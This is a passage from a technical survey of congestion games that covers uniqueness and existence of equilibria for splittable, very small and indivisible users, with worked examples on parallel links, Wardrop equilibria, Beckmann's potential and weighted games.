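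In the four-node example, the larger user's change in flow consists of two loops, one through A and one through B, each closed by the direct link. The larger user's flow rises while the load falls on A→D in one loop and on O→B in the other. The smaller user's change is a single loop that includes O→D, where its flow rises while the load falls. Neither user has an agreeing cycle, so the lemma does not rule out two equilibria.

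The argument assumes that a user's marginal cost rises when its flow rises and the load does not fall. Bhaskar and colleagues require only that the unit cost c(s) be nondecreasing in the load s and that s c(s) be strictly convex, which does not guarantee this. The unit cost s/(1 + s) meets both conditions, but a user with 9 units of a load of 9 has a marginal cost of 0.99, while a user with 9.1 units of a load of 10 has a marginal cost of about 0.984. The assumption does hold when unit costs are strictly increasing and convex.

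A network guarantees a unique equilibrium, whatever the costs, if every possible set of changes on it contains an agreeing cycle.

With two users, the networks that guarantee a single equilibrium are the generalised series-parallel ones, even if the users have different sources, destinations and costs. These networks are built from a single link by repeatedly adding a parallel copy of a link, splitting a link in two with a new node, or attaching a new node by a single link. Equivalently, deleting links and merging their endpoints can never produce four nodes that are all joined to one another. The example's network consists of four such nodes and their six links, so it is the smallest possible counterexample.

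Suppose there are many users of two types, where users of the same type have the same source, destination and demand. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when everyone travels from s to t and the network is built from a single s–t link by only copying and splitting links. This condition isn't necessary, although they say it is. The loop argument for identical users shows that users of one type route their traffic the same way on any network, so their changes between two equilibria can be added together and treated as one user's. Any generalised series-parallel network therefore guarantees a single equilibrium for two types.

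With more than two types of user, the class of networks that guarantee a single equilibrium shrinks to generalised nearly parallel networks. These are built from blocks, each a set of separate paths between two hubs, and blocks may be joined only at single nodes. The smallest network outside the class has three nodes and five links: two from the source to a middle node, two from there to the destination, and one directly from source to destination. Bhaskar and colleagues construct two equilibria on it with 200 users, 198 of whom are identical.

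### When users face different costs

Richman and Shimkin had already studied networks with two-way links in which all users share a source and a destination but each may have its own costs. They proved that the equilibrium is unique for every number of users and all costs of the kind in the parallel-links theorem if and only if the network is nearly parallel or a chain of nearly parallel networks. The class comes from Milchtaich's *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (2005), which studies small users. In the most general nearly parallel network, the source and the destination are each joined by one link to each of two hubs, A and B, and any number of links join the hubs directly.

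With more than two types of user, letting users have different costs does not shrink the class of networks that guarantee a single equilibrium. But where a network has several equilibria, it can make them much further apart. One of Richman and Shimkin's counterexamples uses the same five-link graph with the source moved. Links P and Q lead from the source to a middle node, link M leads from there to the destination, and links R and V go directly from the source to the destination. Each of the three users has two routes with costs low enough to use.

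| User | Demand | Route and total cost in one equilibrium | Route and total cost in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | R, 252 | Q and M, 72 |
| 2 | 4 | P and M, 80 | R, 16 |
| 3 | 4 | Q and M, 48 | V, 100 |

User 1's unit cost is 7s on R and s on Q. On M it is s up to a load of 6 and (e^(3(s − 6)) + 17)/3 beyond that, which joins smoothly. When users 2 and 3 are on M, its load is 8, and user 1's marginal cost is about 144 on the route through M and 84 on R. When they are elsewhere, it is 24 on the route through M and 28 on R. The other users' cost functions have a similar shape, so each user's choice gives the others a reason to stay on their routes. Every user strictly prefers its route in both equilibria, and user 1's total cost is three and a half times as high in one as in the other.

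Even fewer layouts guarantee a single equilibrium if traffic in both directions adds to the same load, as on a narrow street. Harks and Timmermans take a triangle in which each of three users must send one unit between a different pair of corners. At load s, a user's unit cost is s³ on its direct side and s + 1 on each of the other two. If everyone goes direct, each user's marginal cost is 1 + 3 = 4, the same as by the detour, so this is an equilibrium, and each user's total cost is 1. If everyone takes the detour, every load is 2 and the marginal cost of either option is 8, so this is also an equilibrium, although each user's total cost is now 6. Harks and Timmermans conclude that, with arbitrary sources, destinations and user-specific costs, such networks guarantee a single equilibrium only if they have no loop of three or more links, which leaves trees whose links may have parallel copies.

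A one-way triangle guarantees a single equilibrium because it consists of two paths between two hubs. The agreeing-cycle argument requires the users' changes in flow to add up to the change in load. That requirement fails when users travelling in opposite directions both add to the load.

### Options that form a polymatroid

Congestion games need not involve routes. Suppose a company must keep two copies of one terabyte of data on different servers, and has three servers to choose from. It can split the data, so it can store any amounts that total two terabytes, with at most one on each server. Several companies share the servers, and each server's price per terabyte rises with its load.

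The company's options form a polymatroid. In general, give a user a cap on how much it may place on each group T of resources, written cap(T). The caps define a polymatroid if they satisfy three conditions:

- cap(∅) = 0.
- cap(S) ≤ cap(T) whenever T contains S.
- cap(S) + cap(T) ≥ cap(S ∪ T) + cap(S ∩ T).

The last condition means that adding a resource to a group raises the cap by no more than adding the same resource to a smaller group within that group. The user may choose any nonnegative amounts that stay within every cap and add up to the cap for all the resources combined. For the company, the cap is 1 for a single server and 2 for any two or all three. A user splitting a demand d across parallel links has a cap of d for every non-empty group. A farm that needs 6 units and can draw at most 3 from the well has caps of 3 for the well, 6 for the mains and 6 for both.

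A choice between a direct link and a two-link detour does not meet this condition, because a unit that moves to the detour counts on two links instead of one, which changes the total load.

In November 2026 Harks proved that the equilibrium is unique whenever each user's options form a polymatroid and the unit costs are continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex. Users may have different polymatroids and different costs. The proof extends the one for parallel links and again deals with loads first. Suppose that x and y are equilibria with different loads, and let S be the set of resources that carry less in x than in y. Some user i places less on S in x than in y. An exchange property of polymatroids then provides a change h in user i's allocation with these features:

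- User i could make the change h starting from x, and the reverse change starting from y.
- h adds only to resources in S that user i uses less in x than in y.
- h removes only from resources outside S that user i uses more in x than in y.

Where h adds use, the load and user i's own use are both lower in x than in y, so user i's marginal cost is lower in x. Where h removes use, the load is at least as high in x and user i's own use is higher, so user i's marginal cost is higher in x. It follows that h changes user i's cost at a strictly lower rate in x than in y. But x is an equilibrium, so h can't reduce user i's cost there, and the rate in x is at least zero. Since y is also an equilibrium, reversing h can't reduce user i's cost there, and the rate in y is at most zero, which is a contradiction. If all loads are equal, the same argument works with S as the set of resources that some user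 uses less in x.

Harks and Timmermans had proved uniqueness only for polymatroids in which users can get from one allocation to another through swaps between pairs of resources, each possible in both directions. They left open whether it held for all polymatroids. The difficulty appears when users must keep a whole network connected and so spread their demand over spanning trees, sets of links that join all the nodes without forming a loop. In a network of four nodes, all joined to one another, take the trees {12, 13, 24} and {14, 23, 34}, where 12 is the link between nodes 1 and 2. Suppose an exchange must move 13 and 24 from the first tree to the second, and 14 and 23 from the second to the first. Any single swap among these links creates a loop in one of the trees. Harks proved uniqueness for all polymatroids with an older theorem by Greene, which allows several links to move at once.

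So users who spread their demand over spanning trees of this network always have a single equilibrium, while two users who choose routes through it may have two equilibria. Harks and Timmermans had also shown why the theorem can't extend much further, using a model in which users spread a demand over permitted sets of resources. If three users each have sets that lack the exchange structure behind polymatroids, one can always overlap their resources and choose costs that produce several equilibria. The triangle is their standard construction.

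For linear unit costs with positive slopes, Harks also gives an algorithm that computes the equilibrium exactly in polynomial time when all caps are whole numbers. It first makes users allocate in large packets and then repeatedly halves the packet size. This works because, with n users and m resources, no load differs between the equilibria for packet sizes k and h by more than a constant times nm²(k + h), whatever the costs. Similarly, if every cap changes by at most Δ, no equilibrium load changes by more than a constant times nm²Δ.

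## When every user is very small

The limits on steepness and network layout arise because a user who splits its load takes into account that adding a unit to a resource raises the cost of the units it already has there, by x_i c′(s). A very small user has almost no other units there, so it compares only unit costs, and most of the limits disappear.

John Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, stated the equilibrium condition for this case in 1952: "The journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and less than a single vehicle would need on any unused route. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, trace the idea back to Kohl in 1841 and Knight in 1924. In the modern definition of a Wardrop equilibrium, all the routes in use between two points cost the same and no unused route costs less, so an unused route may cost the same as the used ones. A route's cost is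 the sum of the unit costs on its roads at the current loads.

Whether an equilibrium exists here depends on allowing ties in cost. When small households share the well, all of them end up using it at 12 a unit, and the unused mains also costs 12. Wardrop's strict wording requires an unused option to cost more than the one in use, so this would not be an equilibrium. No other equilibrium would exist either, because the well is cheaper as soon as anyone uses the mains.

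Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, assume that each road user takes traffic conditions as given. They set aside large trucking firms and the armed forces, which can noticeably affect traffic, as exceptions.

### One function to minimise

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a book that Yale University Press published in 1956, turned Wardrop's condition into an optimisation problem. Let A_e(s) be the area under the unit-cost curve c_e of road e, from 0 to s. The equilibrium loads are those that minimise

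B(s) = A_1(s_1) + … + A_m(s_m)

over all the loads that the traffic could produce.

When a little traffic moves from route p to route q, the area for each road e on q grows at the rate c_e(s_e), and the area for each road e on p shrinks at the rate c_e(s_e). B therefore changes at a rate equal to the cost of q minus the cost of p. At a minimum of B no such move lowers it, so no route in use costs more than another route between the same points.

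Conversely, in a Wardrop equilibrium all traffic is on the cheapest routes at current costs. Any other feasible loads y would cost at least as much at those same costs:

c_1(s_1)(y_1 − s_1) + … + c_m(s_m)(y_m − s_m) ≥ 0.

This is a variational inequality with unit costs in place of the marginal costs that apply to splitting users. If c_e is continuous and nondecreasing, A_e has a nondecreasing slope, so it is convex and lies above its tangents. B(y) − B(s) is therefore at least the left side of the inequality, which is nonnegative, so s minimises B.

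With small users, the unit cost needs to be neither convex nor differentiable. The cost s²/(1 + s²) failed the convexity test for splitting users, and a single user with 6 units to divide over two such resources had two best responses. Six units of small users have only one equilibrium, an even split with a unit cost of 0.9 on each resource. The link with a kink in its cost gave two splitting users infinitely many equilibria, but small users have only one, with a load of 13/12 on that link. The eighth-power cost was too steep for two splitting users on a general network, but it causes no difficulty for small users. Jacquot and Wan (2018) draw the same contrast in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*. For small users, the variational inequality characterises an equilibrium if unit costs are monotone, while for splitting users they also require convexity.

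B is a potential function, not the total cost. If the load on the well is s, then B = s²/2 + 12(12 − s), which is lowest at s = 12. The total cost, s² + 12(12 − s), is lowest at s = 6. In *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) compare B to potential energy, since a driver who switches to a lower-cost route reduces B by the amount saved.

Beckmann and his co-authors gave no method for computing the minimum. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) reports that the book had eight favourable reviews, none of which recognised the significance of the formula, and that it took more than a decade to attract researchers' attention. Planners later adopted Frank and Wolfe's method, which at each step shifts a fraction of all traffic onto the routes that currently have the lowest cost. Correa and Stier-Moses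 report that it tends to zigzag near the equilibrium, though most commercial programs still used it in 2010.

### What is unique and what is not

If every unit cost is strictly increasing, B is strictly convex in the loads, so the equilibrium loads are unique. If some unit costs are flat over a range, the loads can differ between equilibria, but the cost of each road is the same in all of them. Every point between two minimisers of a convex function is also a minimiser, so each A_e must be a straight line between the two loads, and c_e is constant there. For example, if two mains companies both charge 12, users can divide between them in any way, and everyone pays 12.

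Who takes which route is usually not unique. Suppose 60 cars drive from one town to another through a junction. Two identical roads, A and B, lead to the junction, and two more, C and D, lead on from it. In equilibrium each road carries 30 cars. The cars from A could all continue on C and those from B on D, or each group could split evenly between C and D. Each road's load and each driver's cost are the same in both cases.

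The difference matters to planners who want to know which neighbourhoods use a road, or how many of the cars on it still have cold engines, which pollute more. Boyles and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to choose the pattern that would be most likely if drivers picked independently among routes of equal cost. Here that puts 15 cars on each of the four routes. This pattern can arise from about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ times as many assignments of individual drivers as the one where everyone from A continues on C. Boyles and colleagues know of little or no research that tests the principle directly.

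### Two roads

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, one unit of traffic can take road 1, which has a cost of 1 at any load, or road 2, which has a cost of s at load s. This is the same choice as the one between the well and the mains, but in smaller units, so small users again all take road 2, and each has a cost of 1.

Now let n equal splitting users each control 1/n of the traffic. By symmetry each has s/n on road 2, where its marginal cost is s + s/n. Setting this equal to 1 gives

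s = n/(n + 1).

The average cost is s² + (1 − s), which works out at 1 − n/(n + 1)².

| Users | Load on road 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 splitting user | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 splitting users | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 10 splitting users | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 splitting users | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Small users | 1 | 1 |

A single user counts all of the delay that its traffic causes, so it chooses what a planner would. With more users, each counts a smaller part of the delay it causes. Very small users count none of it and get no benefit from road 2. Their average cost is 4/3 of the planner's, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio is never higher on any network whose unit costs are linear with nonnegative coefficients.

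### Many splitting users

As n grows, the load n/(n + 1) tends to 1, the load for small users. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte showed in 1985 that this convergence holds in general. Their paper, first issued as the report *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), studies users who can split their traffic among routes in a network where demand may depend on the cost of travel. If n smaller copies replace each user, the equilibrium loads tend to those of a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows.

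With n identical users, the equilibrium loads minimize a weighted sum of the total area under the unit-cost curves, which is Beckmann's function, and the total cost. The weights are (n − 1)/n and 1/n, so the sum equals the total cost when n = 1 and approaches Beckmann's function as n grows.

For users who differ, Haurie and Marcotte's proof compares two variational inequalities, as *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) describes. The link between them is short. Adding up the splitting users' first-order conditions gives, for any feasible loads y,

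the sum over roads of c_e(s_e)(y_e − s_e) ≥ −d × the sum over roads of c_e′(s_e) y_e,

where d is the largest demand of any single user. As d shrinks to zero, so does the right side, and every limit of the equilibrium loads satisfies the small users' inequality exactly.

For parallel links, Jacquot and Wan extend the result to users who also differ in their action sets and private benefits, and they bound the distance between the splitting users' equilibria and the limit. They point out that these equilibria need not be unique before the limit, but all of them approach the same Wardrop equilibrium as the users become smaller.

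Users can also be small because each is rarely present. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which each driver is on the road with a small probability. The loads stay random however many drivers there are, but they approach Poisson distributions, which describe counts of many rare, independent events. The means of these distributions form a Wardrop equilibrium for suitably adjusted costs. Two years of Thursday-morning counts on a road in Dublin roughly follow a Poisson distribution.

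### Roads that slow one another

Beckmann's formula assumes that the cost of a road depends only on its own load. At a junction where one road must give way to another, it does not. If c_e depends on all the loads, a function with these costs as its slopes exists only if

∂c_e/∂s_f = ∂c_f/∂s_e for every pair of roads e and f,

because the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation. Stella Dafermos used this symmetry condition in the early 1970s to extend Beckmann's approach. Boyles and colleagues doubt that it often holds. An extra car on a motorway delays the cars waiting to join it much more than an extra car on the slip road delays the motorway.

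Even when the function exists, it may not be convex. Boyles and colleagues give an example in which 6 units of traffic choose between two roads with costs

c_1 = s_1 + 2s_2 and c_2 = 2s_1 + s_2.

The effects are symmetric, and the function is (s_1² + s_2²)/2 + 2s_1s_2. The three equilibria are an even split, where each driver's cost is 9, and all traffic on either road, where each driver's cost is 6 and the other road would cost 12. The function is 27 at the even split, its highest point, and 18 at the other two equilibria. The even split is unstable because moving a few drivers gives the road they join the lower cost.

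A more realistic example has 1,800 vehicles an hour. Road 1 always takes 300 seconds. Road 2 takes 120 seconds when empty, but its drivers must wait for gaps in the traffic from road 1. Three equilibria are possible:

- Nobody takes road 1, and road 2 takes 182 seconds.
- 362 vehicles take road 1, and both roads take 300 seconds.
- 892 vehicles take road 1, and both roads take 300 seconds.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. Shortening road 1 slightly would bring no benefit in the stable equilibrium where nobody uses that road, but it would be useful in the other stable equilibrium, so a planner cannot value the project without knowing which one will occur.

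The variational inequality still defines the equilibrium when there is no function to minimise. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, developed the theory for towns where junction delays depend on the traffic on intersecting roads, and Dafermos recognised Smith's condition as a variational inequality in 1980. If costs are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. Every solution is an equilibrium, without the convexity that splitting users would need, because a small user's own choice does not change the costs it faces.

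Uniqueness of the loads follows if the costs are strictly monotone, which means that

(c(s) − c(y)) · (s − y) > 0 for any two different sets of loads.

The proof is the same as for Rosen's condition, with unit costs in place of marginal costs. When each cost depends only on its own road's load, the left side is a sum of terms (c_e(s_e) − c_e(y_e))(s_e − y_e), and this sum is positive if costs are strictly increasing, whatever their curvature. When roads interact, the left side can be negative even if every cost increases with every load. In the example with 6 units, it is −72 for the loads (0, 6) and (6, 0). Roughly, each road's own load must affect its cost more than the loads on other roads do.

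### Users who face different costs

Drivers may also differ in how much congestion bothers them, or in their vehicles. Suppose there are several classes of small user, each with its own unit cost on every road. We can give each class its own copy of the network, so that a lorry on a road raises the cost of the cars' copy of that road. The symmetry condition then requires the classes' unit costs to rise equally steeply at every load, so they can differ only by constants. A toll that some drivers mind more than others creates such a difference. Milchtaich shows that the loads and each user's cost are still unique in this case.

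Larger differences can produce several equilibria. One of Milchtaich's examples uses the five-link network that Richman and Shimkin used for three users who split their traffic. Traffic takes either P or Q and then M, or one of the direct links R and V. For each class, all but two routes have prohibitively high costs, and the cost of M is s for everyone.

| Class | Share of traffic | Other unit costs | Route and cost in one equilibrium | Route and cost in the other |
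|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4/13 | R: 3.1 + s; Q: 8s | R, 3.41 | Q and M, 3.08 |
| II | 5/13 | Q: s; V: 0.5 + s | Q and M, 0.77 | V, 0.88 |
| III | 4/13 | V: 8s; P: 2.1 + s | V, 2.46 | P and M, 3.02 |

In both equilibria, every user strictly prefers their own route. The effects between classes are not symmetric, because class II traffic on Q raises class I's cost there eight times as fast as class I traffic raises class II's. When class II is on Q, it deters class I from using that route, and when it is on V, it deters class III. Class I prefers the second equilibrium, while the others prefer the first, which has the lower average cost (2.10 against 2.22).

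Milchtaich's other example is a network with two links from the origin to a middle node, two links from there to the destination, and one direct link from origin to destination. It has a continuum of equilibria, although every unit cost is strictly increasing. Within each equilibrium all users have the same cost, but that cost ranges from 18/7 to 24/7, so it is a third higher in the worst equilibrium than in the best.

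An equilibrium still exists in such games, and one way to prove this uses convexity in each user's own action. Shimkin outlines a method that replaces each class with a single imaginary user. This user's cost can be taken as the sum, over all roads, of the area under the class's unit-cost curve between the load of the other classes and the total load. The slope of this cost in the user's own flow on each road is the class's unit cost there. If unit costs are continuous and nondecreasing, the cost is therefore convex in the user's own action, and the existence theorem for convex costs applies. The Nash equilibria of the imaginary users are exactly the Wardrop equilibria of the classes. With only one class, the imaginary user's cost is Beckmann's function.

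For users who share an origin and a destination, Milchtaich determined which networks guarantee unique equilibrium costs for all strictly increasing unit costs, however much the classes differ. These are the nearly parallel networks and chains of them. Richman and Shimkin later found the same networks for users who can split their traffic. Milchtaich's result needs strictly increasing costs because a class unaffected by congestion may be indifferent between two roads, and moving it from one to the other changes everyone else's costs.

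Equilibria are also harder to compute when classes differ. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode (2020) note that convex programming finds a Wardrop equilibrium in polynomial time when all users face the same costs, but they prove that the problem is PPAD-complete when each class has its own linear unit costs.

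## Users who cannot split their demand

A commuter with one car must choose one road, and a farm with one pipe must use either the well or the mains. Convexity in a player's own action doesn't apply when the player chooses from a finite list, so such a game may have only a mixed equilibrium, as the coin game does.

### Users of equal size

Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, proved that a pure equilibrium always exists when users of equal size each choose one route through a network. Each user pays the sum of the unit costs on the links of their route. The unit cost of link e is c_e(k) when k users take it, and the result holds for any such costs.

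Suppose that three drivers choose between two roads, with these travel times in minutes:

| Drivers on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Road B | 6 | 7 | 15 |

The times on road A are not convex, because the second driver adds 6 minutes and the third adds only 1. Rosenthal's function P is the sum, over all roads, of the time with one driver, the time with two, and so on up to the number of drivers on that road.

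If all three drivers start on A, each needs 11 minutes and P = 4 + 10 + 11 = 25. One driver moves to B and needs 6 minutes, which saves 5, and P also falls by 5, to (4 + 10) + 6 = 20. The two drivers left on A now need 10 minutes each. One of them moves to B, where each driver then needs 7 minutes. This saves the driver who moved 3 minutes, and P falls by 3, to 4 + (6 + 7) = 17. The driver still on A needs 4 minutes and would need 15 on B, while a driver returning to A would need 10 minutes instead of 7. No driver can save time by moving, so this is an equilibrium.

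The general proof follows the same steps. Let k be the number of users on link e before a user switches routes. P rises by c_e(k + 1), the user's new cost on e, for each link e that the user joins, and falls by c_e(k), the user's old cost on e, for each link e that the user leaves. Links on both routes do not change. P therefore changes by as much as the user's own cost, so it is a potential function. There are finitely many profiles, so P is lowest at one of them, and no user can gain by moving from there. Users who keep making profitable moves one at a time must also stop eventually, because P falls at each move.

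The proof works for costs of any shape. They need not be convex, and Rosenthal notes that they need not even be nonnegative or nondecreasing. P is the area under the unit cost drawn as a step function, so it is the counterpart of Beckmann's function for small users.

Modeling indivisible users as many small ones can still give a poor forecast. In another of Rosenthal's examples, six users each send one unit from the same node to a different destination. Each has a private direct route that costs 40x² when it carries x units, and an indirect route over a shared link that costs 7 plus its load. If each unit consisted of many small users, half of it would take each route, and both routes would cost 10 (40/4 on the direct route and 7 + 3 on the indirect one). An indivisible user would pay 40 on the direct route and at most 13 on the indirect one, so all six take the shared link, and its load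 is 6 instead of the forecast 3.

### Several equilibria with convex costs

The equilibrium may not be unique even when unit costs are strictly convex. Suppose one user travels from node A to node C and another from node B to C. Each can go directly or through the other's starting node. The links from A to C and from B to C each have unit cost s² at load s. The link between A and B has unit cost s²/4, and traffic in both directions counts towards its load.

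- If both users go directly, each pays 1. A detour would cost 1/4 + 4 = 4.25.
- If both take the detour, the link between A and B costs 1, and each user has its final link to itself, so each pays 2. A user who went directly instead would share its final link and pay 4.

Both profiles are equilibria, and in each one every user strictly prefers not to switch. P is 2 when both users go directly, 3.25 when both take the detour and 5.25 when only one does. Beckmann's function falls all along the straight line from the detour equilibrium to the direct one, but these users cannot follow that line because they move one at a time, each with its whole demand.

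The network comes from *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015), which places N users at each node and uses linear costs. With n users on a link, let the unit cost be n/N between A and B and 10n/N on the final links. In every equilibrium the same number of users takes the detour from each side, and that number can be anything from 0 to 5 (if N is at least 5). With 10 users at each node, the total cost of the worst of these six equilibria is 5 per cent higher than that of the best. With 100 users at each node there are still six equilibria, but the gap is 0.05 per cent, which is consistent with small users having a single equilibrium.

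### Users of different sizes

Rosenthal's proof works only if every user adds the same amount to the load. Suppose users of sizes 1 and 2 join an empty link one after the other, and P is the sum of their costs on arrival. If the smaller user joins first, P is c(1) + 2c(3). If the larger user joins first, P is 2c(2) + c(3). These sums are equal only if c(2) is the average of c(1) and c(3), which is true for a linear cost but not for s². Otherwise P depends on the order of arrival, so it is not a function of the profile alone.

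A pure equilibrium can fail to exist when users cannot split their demand. Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, credits Lavy Libman and Ariel Orda with the first example, from 2001. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, give one in which every unit cost is an increasing, convex polynomial of degree at most 2. User 1, of size 1, and user 2, of size 2, both travel from O to D.

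| Link | Unit cost at load s | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O→A | 3s² | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| O→B | s + 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| A→B | 6s² | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| A→D | s² + 44 | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| B→D | 13s | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| O→D | 47s | 47 | 94 | 141 |

Start with user 1 on the direct link, at 47, and user 2 on O→A→D, at 12 + 48 = 60. User 1 can do better by way of both A and B, at 27 + 6 + 13 = 46. But its arrival on O→A raises user 2's cost to 27 + 48 = 75, and user 2 can pay 35 + 39 = 74 on O→B→D. The moves then continue until they return to the start:

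| User 1's route | User 2's route | Who moves, and where | Mover's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| O→D | O→A→D | User 1 to O→A→B→D | 47 to 46 |
| O→A→B→D | O→A→D | User 2 to O→B→D | 75 to 74 |
| O→A→B→D | O→B→D | User 1 to O→D | 48 to 47 |
| O→D | O→B→D | User 2 to O→A→D | 61 to 60 |

No other profile is an equilibrium either. User 2's only best response is O→B→D if user 1 passes through A, and O→A→D otherwise. User 1's only best response is O→A→B→D if user 2 takes O→A→D, and the direct link if user 2 takes O→B→D.

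There is a mixed equilibrium in which each user chooses between its two routes in the table with equal probability. Goemans and colleagues regard randomising as unrealistic in many games and propose the sink equilibrium instead. This is a set of profiles in which best-response moves can lead from any profile to any other but never out of the set. Here it consists of the four profiles in the table. If a randomly chosen user plays a best response at each step, the users' total cost averages 182, about 9 per cent above the lowest possible total of 167. For polynomial costs in general, Goemans and colleagues bound the ratio of the average total to the lowest by a number that depends only on the degree.

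### Which unit costs are safe

Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, determined which sets of continuous unit costs are consistent, meaning that every game with costs from the set has a pure equilibrium, whatever the users' sizes and options.

For games with two users, a set is consistent exactly when each cost in it is monotonic and any two nonconstant costs satisfy c_1(s) = a c_2(s) + b for some constants a and b. For games with three or more users, a set is consistent exactly when it contains

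- only affine costs, as + b, or
- only exponential costs, ae^(φs) + b, with the same φ for every resource.

The affine case, which Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis had already proved, has a simple potential. If the users put x_1, …, x_n on a link with unit cost as + b, let the link contribute

a(x_1² + … + x_n² + the sum of x_i x_j over all pairs of users) + bs.

The terms that contain x_i add up to x_i(as + b), which is user i's bill. So when user i moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as user i's bill does.

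For exponential costs ae^(φs) with positive φ, add up ae^(φs) over all links. When a user of size w changes route, this sum changes by (1 − e^(−φw)) times the change in the user's cost per unit. The factor is positive, so every profitable move lowers the sum. Because the factor depends on φ, this works only if all links share the same φ. (The constants b need a small extra term.)

The condition for two users allows more cost functions because the users affect each other only on links they share. Suppose each link's cost is a_e c(s) + b_e, with a_e positive and c strictly increasing. Sharing link e then raises user 1's cost per unit by a_e(c(w_1 + w_2) − c(w_1)) and user 2's by a_e(c(w_1 + w_2) − c(w_2)). The ratio of the two increases is the same on every link, so rescaling the users' costs gives a potential. This argument does not apply to the game of Goemans and colleagues, which mixes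 linear and quadratic costs.

When users cannot split their demand, a convex unit cost is neither necessary nor sufficient to guarantee a pure equilibrium. The concave cost 1 − e^(−s) guarantees one, but the convex cost s² does not when there are three users. Users who can split their demand have a unique equilibrium, however many users there are, for any cubic cost with nonnegative coefficients. Harks and Klimm point out that the fourth-power road formula and the queueing delay 1/(C − s) each allow a game of three indivisible users, all facing the same cost function, that has no pure equilibrium. With two such users, queueing delays guarantee a pure equilibrium if every link has the same capacity.

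Some games have an equilibrium even when their costs fall outside the classification. If each user chooses a single link from a set of parallel ones, a pure equilibrium exists for all nondecreasing unit costs and all user sizes. The proof lists the users' unit costs from highest to lowest. When a user moves to a link where its unit cost is lower, the move harms only the users already on that link. Their unit cost now equals the mover's, which is less than the mover's was before. Each move therefore lowers the list in dictionary order, so play cannot cycle.

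Milchtaich determined which layouts guarantee an equilibrium for all nondecreasing costs, provided that smaller users have at least as many options as larger ones. These are parallel links, a few other networks such as the one above without its direct link O→D, and chains of these layouts. With the direct link, the network has four nodes that are all connected to each other, the same layout as the example in which Bhaskar and colleagues found two equilibria for users who can split their demand.

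The savings that drive a cycle may be small. In the example above, the largest is about 2 per cent, and user 2 would save only 1.3 per cent by leaving the second profile, so play would stop there if users ignored savings of that size. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) reports that, with polynomial costs of degree d, there is always a profile in which no user can cut its cost by more than a factor of d. However, Hansknecht and colleagues found two-user games with polynomial costs in which, at every profile, some user can cut its cost by a factor of about 1.15.

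### Demand that moves in packets

Between users who split freely and users who cannot split at all are those who divide their demand into whole packets. Rosenthal's example is a taxi dispatcher. User 1 sends one taxi from A to B, and user 2, the dispatcher, sends two from A to C. Any taxi can go directly or by way of the third node. The unit costs are:

- A→B: 2s + 3
- A→C: 0 for one taxi, 6 for two and 7 for three
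- B→C: 4s
- C→B: 0

Each cell below gives user 1's cost and then the dispatcher's total for both taxis.

| | Both taxis via B | One each way | Both direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 direct | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| User 1 via C | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

If user 1 goes directly, the dispatcher sends one taxi directly and one via C, at a cost of 11. User 1 then prefers to go via C, at a cost of 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher responds by sending both taxis directly, at a cost of 14 instead of 15. User 1 then returns to its direct link, at a cost of 5 instead of 7. The dispatcher splits the taxis again and the cycle repeats, so there is no pure equilibrium.

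The cycle arises because the cost of A→C rises by 6 and then by only 1. Sending a second taxi on that link adds 12 to the dispatcher's cost when user 1 is elsewhere, but only 8 when user 1 is there. The dispatcher therefore sends its second taxi there when user 1 uses the link, which makes user 1 leave.

Carol Meyers proved that a pure equilibrium always exists when unit costs are linear. This follows from the potential for affine costs, which does not depend on which amounts x_i a user may choose. Dunkel and Schulz showed that deciding whether a packet game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete in general. *Sensitivity Analysis for Convex Separable Optimization over Integral Polymatroids* (2016) reports both results. It also reports that Tran-Thanh and colleagues used convexity to prove that a pure equilibrium exists if each packet uses a single resource and unit costs are nonnegative, nondecreasing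 and convex.

One way to prove this is to add packets one at a time. Suppose the packets so far are in equilibrium, with load s_e on resource e. A user places one more packet wherever it adds least to that user's bill, so one resource f now has one packet too many. The only packets that anyone may want to move are those on f. If a user moves one from f to g, the load on f returns to s_f and g has the extra packet. At every stage, then, exactly one resource is one packet above its old load, and a user's kth packet on resource e costs that user

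c_e(s_e + 1) + (k − 1)(c_e(s_e + 1) − c_e(s_e))

when it arrives or leaves. These numbers stay fixed throughout, and every move replaces one of the mover's numbers with a smaller one. Each user has only finitely many ways to place its packets, so the moves end, and they end at an equilibrium.

Convexity ensures that a user who accepts a place on f when f is overloaded still wants it when the load falls back to s_f. This fails for the dispatcher's second taxi on A→C, which costs more once user 1 has left. *Resource Competition on Integral Polymatroids* (2014) extends the existence result to users whose options form a polymatroid with whole-number caps and gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium.

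### How close packets come to free division

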